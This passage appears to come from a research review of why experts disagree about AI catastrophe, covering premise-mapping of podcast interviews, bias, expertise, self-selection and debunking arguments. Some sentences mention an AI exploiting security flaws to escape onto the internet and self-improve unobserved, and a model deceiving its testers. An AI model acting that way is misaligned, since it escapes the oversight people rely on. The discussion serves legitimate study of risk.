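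In *Decoding cultural conflicts* (Koçak, Puranam and Yegin, 2023), people who read descriptions of conflicts thought that disagreements about causes were more likely to be resolved than disagreements about values. Yet months of debate in the 2022 tournament and the 2023 project barely changed anyone's mind about AI. Causal beliefs may be just as hard to change as values when nobody can test them.

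Other evidence on public debate points to similar disputes. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, interviewed 57 AI professionals in 2021 and 2023 and analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. They identified three main debates:

- whether people design AI's abilities from the top down or the abilities emerge from training on a massive scale
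- whether AI is a tool or something more like a mind
- whether to speed up or slow down its development

The first is close to the question of whether designers can anticipate what a complex system will do, which Truong and colleagues originally named as the main source of disagreement on existential risk. The second resembles the split between "tool" and "agent" views in Field's survey of AI experts. Anthis and colleagues class the third as a debate about morality, but two people with the same values could still disagree about speed if only one expected a disaster.

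### LeCun and Yampolskiy

Yann LeCun and Yampolskiy, with their estimates of effectively zero and 99%, have both been guests on the podcast. In the revised study, LeCun's conclusion is that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated and manageable, and it rests on 15 premises. Yampolskiy's is that controlling superintelligence is effectively unsolvable in the long run, and it rests on eight. The models found seven conflicts between them, including three roots:

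| Type | LeCun | Yampolskiy |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Superintelligence will arrive gradually, through steadily smarter systems | AI will keep improving, start modifying itself and come into contact with malicious people |
| Causal claim | If some AIs go rogue, good ones can stop them | An existential disaster leaves no second chance |
| Fact | New technologies have always led to countermeasures | An existential disaster leaves no second chance |

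According to the models, the other four conflicts all depend on the forecast. One is over which analogy fits AI. LeCun compares it to the turbojet, which engineers made safe through decades of refinement. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. The other three are over whether developers can add safeguards as they go, whether they can reliably build obedience into AI, and whether better AI is safer.

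This map of the dispute is clear, but some of the models' classifications are doubtful. The second and third roots both conflict with the same premise of Yampolskiy's, so they look like one disagreement about whether people could recover from a failure. The first root may not be a conflict, since AI could arrive gradually and still end up modifying itself. Yampolskiy could accept gradual progress and still say that no test can guarantee the safety of a system that rewrites its own code.

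These premises also don't explain why the two men's estimates are so far apart. Suppose both accept that nobody can guarantee control of AI, and that it has some fixed chance each year of escaping control for good. If that chance is 0.1%, the risk over a century is about 10% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰), but if it is 4.5%, the risk is about 99% (1 − 0.955¹⁰⁰). The method records which premises people disagree about but not how likely they think each one is, and differences in those probabilities could explain most of the gap.

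The map also changed between versions. In the December 2025 version, the models extracted different conclusions from the same two interviews, with 12 premises for LeCun and 31 for Yampolskiy. That version allowed only one root disagreement per pair. The models picked the question of whether people can control advanced AI by design, and labelled it a disagreement about facts. The same claim could count as either a forecast or a causal claim, so the exact percentages for each type deserve less weight than the broad pattern.

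### Similar kinds of premise

Across all topics, pessimistic conclusions had slightly more premises than optimistic ones, with averages of 5.85 and 5.47. The gap was about 0.3 premises after controlling for topic, profession, gender and date.

In the 2023 project, the concerned group seemed more willing than the skeptics to trust long arguments. Counting premises is a poor test of that, because it treats separate reasons and successive steps alike. Most of LeCun's 15 premises are separate reasons for optimism, so his case could still hold without several of them. An argument with only five premises would be more fragile if it needed all of them.

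The two sides also used similar kinds of premises once the team controlled for topic. The shares of facts, forecasts, definitions, causal claims and value judgements differed by at most about one percentage point between arguments for optimistic and pessimistic conclusions.

In the first version, facts made up 48% of optimists' premises about existential risk and at most 32% of pessimists'. The team wrote that optimists argued from known facts, while pessimists argued from mechanisms to possible futures. That would have fitted the 2023 skeptics' distrust of untested theories. The revised comparison pools all topics, so it doesn't rule out a difference specific to existential risk, but it does make it less likely that the two camps argue differently in general.

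There is also little sign that either camp relies on one big theory. The models grouped the arguments about existential risk into 38 optimistic and 32 pessimistic types. The most common pessimistic type, that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would eliminate humanity, makes up about an eighth of the pessimists' arguments. The most common optimistic type, that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term, makes up about a tenth of the optimists'. An individual guest could still be a hedgehog, since people in the same camp could each have a different big theory.

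Guests took different attitudes to different topics in 174 of the 1,047 conclusions that touched on more than one topic. AI researcher Sergey Levine, for example, said the trouble with current systems was poor reliability and human misuse, not that they were too capable. The models classed this as optimistic about existential risk and pessimistic about reliability.

### What arguments can reveal about thinking style

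These similarities are some evidence against the idea that the two camps reason differently, but the five types of premise are a crude measure of reasoning. Someone who searched hard for evidence against their own view and someone who ignored it could both support their conclusions with the same mix of facts and forecasts.

The types also have no clear place for disagreements about what counts as good evidence, which are probably the closest thing in these interviews to a difference in cognitive style. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen told Fridman that arguments for existential risk are untestable and contradict themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky described a specific sequence in which an AI finds security flaws, escapes onto the internet and improves itself unobserved. The models labelled one root of this disagreement a fact and the other a causal claim, but the team describes the disagreement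 as partly about what kind of claim counts as evidence. In a few other pairs, the team classed similar disputes as value judgements. It acknowledges that its categories don't separate disagreements about the world from disagreements about evidence.

The models may also have hidden differences in style by filling in missing premises. Because they assumed that every speaker was trying to be coherent, they could make a careless argument look as orderly as a careful one.

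The reasons people give may also not be the ones that produced their beliefs. Koçak and colleagues warn that people may be unable to say accurately what drove their preferences. In a well-known experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers chose between identical pairs of stockings. The position of the stockings affected their choices, but the shoppers cited qualities of the stockings as their reasons. *Stranger than Fiction*, a paper on such mistaken explanations, points out that position might have made one pair look brighter. In that case, a shopper who said "it was the brightest" would be right about the reason for the choice, even though the stockings were identical.

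People can sometimes report their reasons quite well. In the experiments in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), people chose between options with several features and then said how much each feature had mattered. Their answers correlated with the weights that best fitted their choices, with an average correlation between 0.57 and 0.86 depending on the experiment. However, they were describing choices made in a controlled setting. A podcast guest has an audience to persuade, and may be explaining a belief that formed over decades and was influenced by friends, employers and temperament.

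Fridman's guests are also a small and unusual group. In the first version, academics and executives made up more than 60% of those who discussed AI risk, and about 88% were men. People invited to talk for three hours tend to have strong views and be used to defending them, so their arguments may be more alike than their private thinking.

Even in this group, profession was related to attitude. Across all AI topics, industry leaders had about 1.5 times academics' odds of reaching an optimistic conclusion instead of a neutral one. Guests from the media and the arts were less likely than academics to be neutral, with 2.6 times the odds of reaching a pessimistic conclusion instead of a neutral one and 1.7 times the odds of reaching an optimistic one.

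The same transcripts could support a better test of cognitive style. Researchers could count how often guests raised evidence against their own conclusions without Fridman prompting them, and how often they changed an answer after an objection. They could then ask the guests for their probabilities of AI catastrophe and see whether the counts were related to those probabilities.

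## Bias, expertise or self-selection

The reasons people give for an estimate may not be what produced it, so each side of the dispute over AI has looked for other explanations of its opponents' beliefs. The usual ones are bias, ignorance and self-selection, and people have used all three to explain both worry about AI and the lack of it.

### Bias

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski's talk *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (Idle Words, 2016) is one of the best-known arguments that people who worry about AI are biased. Cegłowski accepted that many people who fear superintelligence are very clever and hard to out-argue. In a passage reprinted by the blog (Roughly) Daily, he asked whether their arguments are right, or whether something about very smart minds leaves them open to "religious conversion". On this account, people who love theories are most at risk, because they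 will follow a series of plausible steps to a conclusion that others would reject at once.

Cegłowski's remedy was to look at strange ideas from the outside as well as the inside. If people in funny robes come to the door and talk about a UFO, the listener can take the inside view and judge each argument, but can also notice the robes and consider how such movements usually turn out. This outside view may give the listener good reason not to join, even if they can't refute the arguments.

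A cruder version of the case blames anxiety. *Paranoia, Cognitive Biases, and Catastrophic Thought Patterns*, a post on an online forum, starts from negativity bias, the tendency to pay more attention to bad news than to good. It then links extreme fear of AI to a need for control, obsessive thinking and even psychiatric disorders, but includes no measurements of anyone. One reader, who was not especially worried about extinction, replied that AI could cause terrible suffering just by disrupting American politics enough that nobody protected trade routes from piracy.

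The evidence for the anxiety explanation is weak. The link between neuroticism and unfavourable views of AI comes from surveys of the public. Participants in the 2022 tournament who were worried about AI also gave higher odds of asteroid disasters, but the concerned group in the 2023 project did not expect the worst on every question.

Unworried people may be biased too, because researchers who have spent decades building AI have a strong motive not to conclude that their work might be catastrophic. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, became publicly concerned about AI in 2023. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he asked how rational colleagues with similar values could disagree so strongly about the dangers. He admitted that he had paid too little attention to the possibility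 of losing control of AI, partly because the research had seemed so far from human abilities. He told TIME that it is "very challenging psychologically" to realise that work meant to benefit humanity might be catastrophic.

Bengio's account is more convincing than an accusation from an opponent, because it describes his own mistake. But it is one person's memory of changing his mind, and someone who had stopped worrying about AI could just as sincerely describe having been caught up in a panic.

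People who trust precedent may also mistake a low estimate for a cautious one. In 2001, Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrated this with a toll bridge. A cautious forecast of its revenue assumes that half as many people as expected will drive across, while a cautious design assumes ten times as many. The engineer doesn't actually expect that many, so the example is a good argument for preparing for a disaster that may be unlikely, but it gives no reason to think the disaster is more likely.

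### Expertise

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Soares now heads, defended the inside perspective in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). It replies to 11 criticisms of the arguments and 11 of the people and ideas as seen from outside. MIRI accepts that looking like a crank is evidence against someone, but argues that once a listener has heard the person's arguments, the quality of those arguments should count for much more than appearance.

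The worried side's strongest claim to expertise is that its members have studied arguments that most critics haven't. One worried reader described holding back for years because a clever person could probably have made a false case sound convincing. This reader was persuaded after reading the critics, who seemed not to understand the main points. In the 2022 tournament, the experts predicted AI's progress better than the superforecasters did, which is some independent evidence of their knowledge. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that people unfamiliar with safety research tended to be less concerned, but the link was weak.

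The unworried forecasters also have relevant expertise. Superforecasters know how seldom dramatic predictions come true, and they have practice in judging how governments and armies behave. Specialist knowledge of AI might sometimes lower estimates as well. At the Harvard talk, only two self-described experts changed their estimates, and both lowered them. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to use points raised in the discussion, such as the possibility that language models understand human values because they learn from human writing. With so few people, this is little more than a guess.

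Months of discussion in the 2022 tournament and the 2023 project changed very little, though talking should have brought the two sides together if each simply had facts that the other lacked. Some expertise is hard to put into words, however. An experienced doctor may sense that a patient is seriously ill before being able to explain why. Doctors develop that sense by seeing many patients and finding out what happened to them. Nobody has had that kind of practice with AI catastrophe, so intuitions about it deserve less trust than a doctor's, whichever side they favour.

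### Self-selection

A group can have unusual views even if its members learn nothing by joining. Suppose there are 10,000 AI researchers, of whom 5% put the risk of catastrophe at 20% and the rest put it at 1%. Safety work appeals more to the more worried researchers, so 10% of them enter it, compared with 0.5% of the others.

| Group | Put risk at 20% | Put risk at 1% | Share worried | Median | Mean |
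|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All researchers | 500 | 9,500 | 5% | 1% | 1.95% |
| Those who enter safety work | 50 | 47.5 | 51% | 20% | 10.7% |
| Those who stay out | 450 | 9,452.5 | 4.5% | 1% | 1.9% |

(The half person is an average, as in a birth rate.) The median among safety researchers is 20 times the median among everyone else, though nobody has changed their mind. The calculation is easiest to follow in odds:

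odds that an entrant is worried = odds that any researcher is worried × ratio of entry rates

= (500 / 9,500) × (10% / 0.5%) ≈ 1.05

The median in this example is very sensitive to the entry rates. If 0.6% of the unworried entered instead of 0.5%, they would number 57, and the median among entrants would drop from 20% back to 1%. The mean would fall only slightly, from 10.7% to 9.9%. A survey of a small, self-selected field should therefore report the whole spread of answers as well as the median.

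The 50 worried researchers in the example dramatically changed the tiny field they joined but barely affected the much larger one they left. But a large field can still be self-selected if it draws people from an even larger population. Kestin and Soares mention that career choice could bias AI researchers towards low estimates, since people who think a technology is very dangerous have less reason to build it.

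The safety researchers may still be right. The numbers in the table would be the same whether the 500 worried people had all found good evidence that the other 9,500 had missed or a frightening film had convinced them. In the first case, they would have had a sound reason for both their estimate and their choice of career. To judge whether the entrants are right, we would have to know why they were worried before they joined.

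Self-selection weakens the evidence an outsider gets from counting how many experts are worried. Someone who already knows that 5% of all researchers are worried learns nothing more about AI from hearing that half of safety researchers are. In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, Ballantyne (2015) mentions the similar case of a juror who knows that a lawyer will look for experts who support the lawyer's side. The juror may discount their testimony without thinking that any of them is biased. Similarly, an outsider can give less weight to the median of a self-selected panel and still take each member's arguments seriously.

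Selection can also happen during an argument. In *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, Noosphere89 (2025) quotes the economist Philip Trammell's account of this. In his account, people who hear an unusual claim listen to the first round of arguments, and those who find it unconvincing leave. The rest raise objections and hear the replies, and then some of them leave too.

For example, suppose the case for a claim has five rounds, and 70% of the people who hear each one find it good enough to continue. Of 10,000 people who hear the first round, 2,401 will hear the fifth and 1,681 will accept it. These believers are 70% of the people who heard the whole case, but only 17% of those who started. The skeptics left at different points, and each of them rejected a step that most people who heard it accepted. To the believers, it seems that nearly everyone who studies the question agrees with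 them and that every skeptic has made some elementary mistake.

The same thing would happen whether the claim was true or false. One commenter added that a movement with a weak argument early in its case may face less criticism later, because its most likely critics have already left. A community of skeptics could form the same way, if people who find the first few rebuttals convincing never read the replies.

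Trammell predicts that most people would remain unconvinced if they were chosen at random and had to hear every argument. The skeptics in the 2023 project came closest to hearing them all and hardly changed their minds, but this only weakly supports the prediction because the organisers had chosen them for their skepticism.

Philosophy of religion has a similar problem. Most philosophers of religion believe in God, though most philosophers do not. In *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, De Cruz (2018) surveyed philosophers of religion about how factors such as upbringing and education had affected their work. De Cruz concluded that these factors definitely influence their views, but gave only "a tentative yes" to whether that should worry them.

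### When the origin of a belief is a reason to doubt it

People often dismiss others by telling them that they believe something only because of their temperament or their friends. Philosophers call this debunking, and they disagree about when it works.

Some causes of a belief are also good reasons for it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of someone who believes a friend's new baby is a boy because they remember that his name is Owen. The memory both explains the belief and supports it. The same is true if a researcher began to fear AI after watching a model deceive its testers. If the researcher instead began to fear AI after moving in with worried housemates, the move explains the fear but doesn't support it, unless the housemates also supplied evidence.

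Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, defines an irrelevant influence as something that affected a person's belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. Her main example is the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. Cohen later noticed that Oxford students of his generation tended to accept a distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, while Harvard students tended to reject it. Both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen was disturbed that his own view seemed to depend on where he had studied.

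White thinks Cohen's real problem is disagreement. If intelligent people with the same evidence reach the opposite conclusion, that alone is a reason for doubt, and the story about Oxford adds nothing. If White is right, learning that their friends influenced them gives safety researchers no new reason for doubt, because they already knew that many intelligent people disagree with them about AI.

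Vavova disagrees, arguing that a person can find out that a belief came from an unreliable source even if nobody disputes it. For example, people might learn that a dictator had brainwashed their entire population. In her clearest case, an imaginary experiment, people read some data on pet therapy and conclude that it works. They then learn that a hidden message had pushed half of them towards a particular reading of the data, but not which half. One of them couldn't settle the matter by replying, "Pet therapy works, and I believe it works, so luckily I wasn't in that half," because that assumes pet therapy works, which is what is in doubt.

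From this, Vavova derives the principle that people should change their confidence in a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. "Independent" means that the reason can't rely on the disputed belief or the arguments for it. The mere possibility of error isn't enough, since otherwise nobody could believe anything.

So Cohen should worry if he has no independent grounds for thinking that one university taught philosophy better than the other. If he had such grounds, the link between university and belief might be harmless. Doctors tend to believe different things about disease from people who never went to medical school, and this gives them no reason to doubt what they learned there.

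The principle gives a way to test both camps in the AI dispute. People worried about AI risk would have to defend their reliability without mentioning the arguments for that risk. They could point to the AI experts' better record on AI progress. But many of them came to the subject through a movement that was already concerned about it, and strong proponents of AI risk in the 2022 tournament overestimated how much other people shared their view. This gives them some independent reason to doubt their own reliability.

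There is also some independent reason to doubt the judgment of the unworried. Superforecasters can cite their records, but these are mostly for short-run questions, and in the 2022 tournament short-run accuracy was almost unrelated to estimates of existential risk. AI developers have their careers, and often a fortune, at stake. Neither the worried nor the unworried have a record of forecasting catastrophes that could remove the doubt.

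The same amount of doubt has very different effects on high and low estimates. Take the two groups' medians in the 2023 project, 20% and 0.12%. Suppose a member of each group thinks there is a 5% chance that their own judgement is unreliable and that the other group's number is the right one to use:

- Worried: 0.95 × 20% + 0.05 × 0.12% ≈ 19%
- Unworried: 0.95 × 0.12% + 0.05 × 20% ≈ 1.1%

The worried person's estimate hardly changes, while the unworried person's becomes about nine times as high. A very low probability is therefore hard to justify if there is any serious chance that the people giving a high one are right. But by the same calculation, the visitors in robes could raise anyone's estimate of a UFO landing just by being certain of it. A listener should give an opponent's number 5% of the weight only if they have independent reason to think the opponent has about a 5% chance of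 being right.

#### Objections to the test

MIRI's reply to Cegłowski suggests the objection that if the arguments about AI are the best evidence available, judging people's reliability without them means ignoring what matters most. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin similarly held that people with good reasons for a belief can consider themselves lucky to have had the upbringing that led them to it. Vavova replies that this goes too far, because someone who learned that a hypnotist had made them believe Portland is the capital of Maine should doubt that belief, however convincing it felt. But the objection has some force for AI, because there is so little else to judge by once the arguments are set aside.

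Another objection is that the evidence may allow more than one reasonable conclusion. *Permission to Believe* (Schoenfield 2014) defends this view and argues that it removes some worries about beliefs that come from a school or community. People who start with different assumptions about how fast the world changes might reasonably reach different estimates of AI risk. But they could still fail by their own standards, for example by claiming to rely on base rates and then choosing only the past cases that suit them. Even if two estimates are both reasonable, a government deciding how much to spend on AI safety needs to know which is closer to the truth.

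*On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* (Yarandi, 2023) describes "gray cases", in which learning about the origin of a belief causes concern but doesn't justify giving it up. Sometimes the right response is just to check the belief. A researcher who is worried about AI catastrophe and realises that all their friends agree with them could spend a month with the best critics of that view before changing their estimate.

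#### Accusing other people of bias

People tend to use debunking arguments against their opponents. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* describes online debate about AI as increasingly tribal, with labels such as "doomer" and "accelerationist". Ballantyne examines several ways someone might conclude that an opponent is biased. The worst is to assume one's own view is right and infer that any equally clever and well-informed person who disagrees must be biased, because this would allow people to dismiss every opponent.

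A better way to show that an opponent is biased is to identify something that usually distorts judgement, show that it applies to them, and check that nothing counteracts it. The father of a boy in a music contest is probably a poor judge of who played best, but we can be less sure of that if he is also a professional judge trained to avoid favouritism. Superforecasters' practice in correcting their own errors might similarly counteract a habit of trusting precedent. Bengio's career gave him a motive to think AI was safe, so that motive can't explain why he came to fear it.

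Forecasters also can't conclude that the other side is biased just because they find no bias in themselves, since most biases can't be detected by looking inward. Psychologists have found that people see much more bias in others than in themselves, partly because they judge others by their behaviour and themselves by looking inward. Ballantyne compares a biased person to a pilot at high altitude, where a lack of oxygen can ruin people's reasoning while leaving them sure that it is fine. Thinking harder won't help, so the pilot needs an oxygen detector. The nearest equivalent for forecasters of AI risk would be a measurement made by someone else, such as a personality test or a record of what the forecasters believed years ago.

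### What each explanation predicts

| | Bias | Expertise | Self-selection | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure to arguments | Changes estimates mainly in people whose temperament it suits | Moves most people towards the better-informed group, and the change lasts | Changes few minds, but decides who keeps listening | Alarming headlines slightly raised the public's concern; short texts had no clear effect on AI experts |
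| Beliefs before entry | Already match temperament | Follow what people have learned, before or after entry | Already differ from outsiders' and change little afterwards | No study; Bengio changed his mind after decades in AI |
| Accuracy | One side's errors lean the same way on many subjects | The informed side does better on related questions | No particular difference | Experts did better on AI progress in 2022; accuracy had almost no link with estimates of risk |
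| Trait scores | Predict estimates among equally informed people | Add little once knowledge is accounted for | Predict who joins | No study of forecasters; weak links with worry in the public |

The predictions about beliefs before entry are the hardest to separate, because a person who learned something important and then joined the field would look exactly like one who joined because of temperament, unless researchers also knew what each had read and when. The informed side should forecast more accurately on questions that depend on its knowledge, but knowing how fast AI will improve may not help anyone judge whether it will kill people.

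### A study that could separate them

The Harvard survey covered a single evening's audience, all of whom had chosen to come. Kestin and Soares asked about prior familiarity only after the talk, which could have changed how much people thought they had already known. A better study would start years earlier, with people who had not yet chosen a field.

1. Researchers recruit 10,000 new graduate students in computer science, economics and public policy. They test the students' open-mindedness, cognitive reflection and Big Five traits, and record what they have read about AI.
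2. The students estimate the probability of AI catastrophe, as the 2022 tournament defined it, in both percentages and odds. They also forecast unrelated disasters and short-run events in AI.
3. The researchers randomly assign them to four groups of 2,500. Over several weeks, one group studies the best case for a high estimate, another the best case for a low one, and a third studies both. The last takes a course on something else. Worried and unworried experts each choose the material for their own side, and everyone takes a test of how well they understood it.
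4. The students repeat their estimates after a week, a year and five years. The researchers record who goes into AI safety, AI development or neither.
5. As events happen, the researchers score the forecasts, especially on questions where worried and unworried people had disagreed.

With the usual 80% chance of detection, the researchers could detect a difference of 2.8 × √(2 / 2,500) ≈ 0.08 standard deviations between the estimates of two of these groups. To test for bias, they would compare a course's effect on the more and less anxious halves of the students, and could detect a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations. If anxious students raised their estimates much more than calm students who had understood the material equally well, temperament would be a likely cause.

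The study would be much weaker at showing whether the courses led people into safety work. If 1% of students normally entered the field, it could reliably detect an effect only if a course roughly doubled that share. About 100 students would enter the field, which is enough to show whether their estimates had been unusual from the start but too few to compare many kinds of entrant.

A lottery for places on an AI safety fellowship would help separate these explanations. Some fellowships probably have more qualified applicants than places. If one chose 200 fellows at random from 400 qualified applicants, it could compare the two groups a year later and detect a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations. Everyone in the comparison would have wanted to join, so self-selection could not explain a difference between the groups. If the fellows' estimates of catastrophe rose and their forecasts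 about AI became more accurate than those of the applicants who missed out, they would probably have learned something. If only their estimates rose, their new colleagues' influence would be a more likely explanation. If neither group's estimates changed but both had started out far higher than other students' estimates, self-selection would account for most of that gap.

The scoring would still cover only events short of catastrophe, such as serious accidents or AI systems temporarily escaping human control. In both parts of the study, the researchers would need to pay people to keep answering after they had lost interest. Otherwise the students who found the arguments unconvincing would drop out first, and the final survey would mostly reach the people Trammell described, who had stayed because they agreed.
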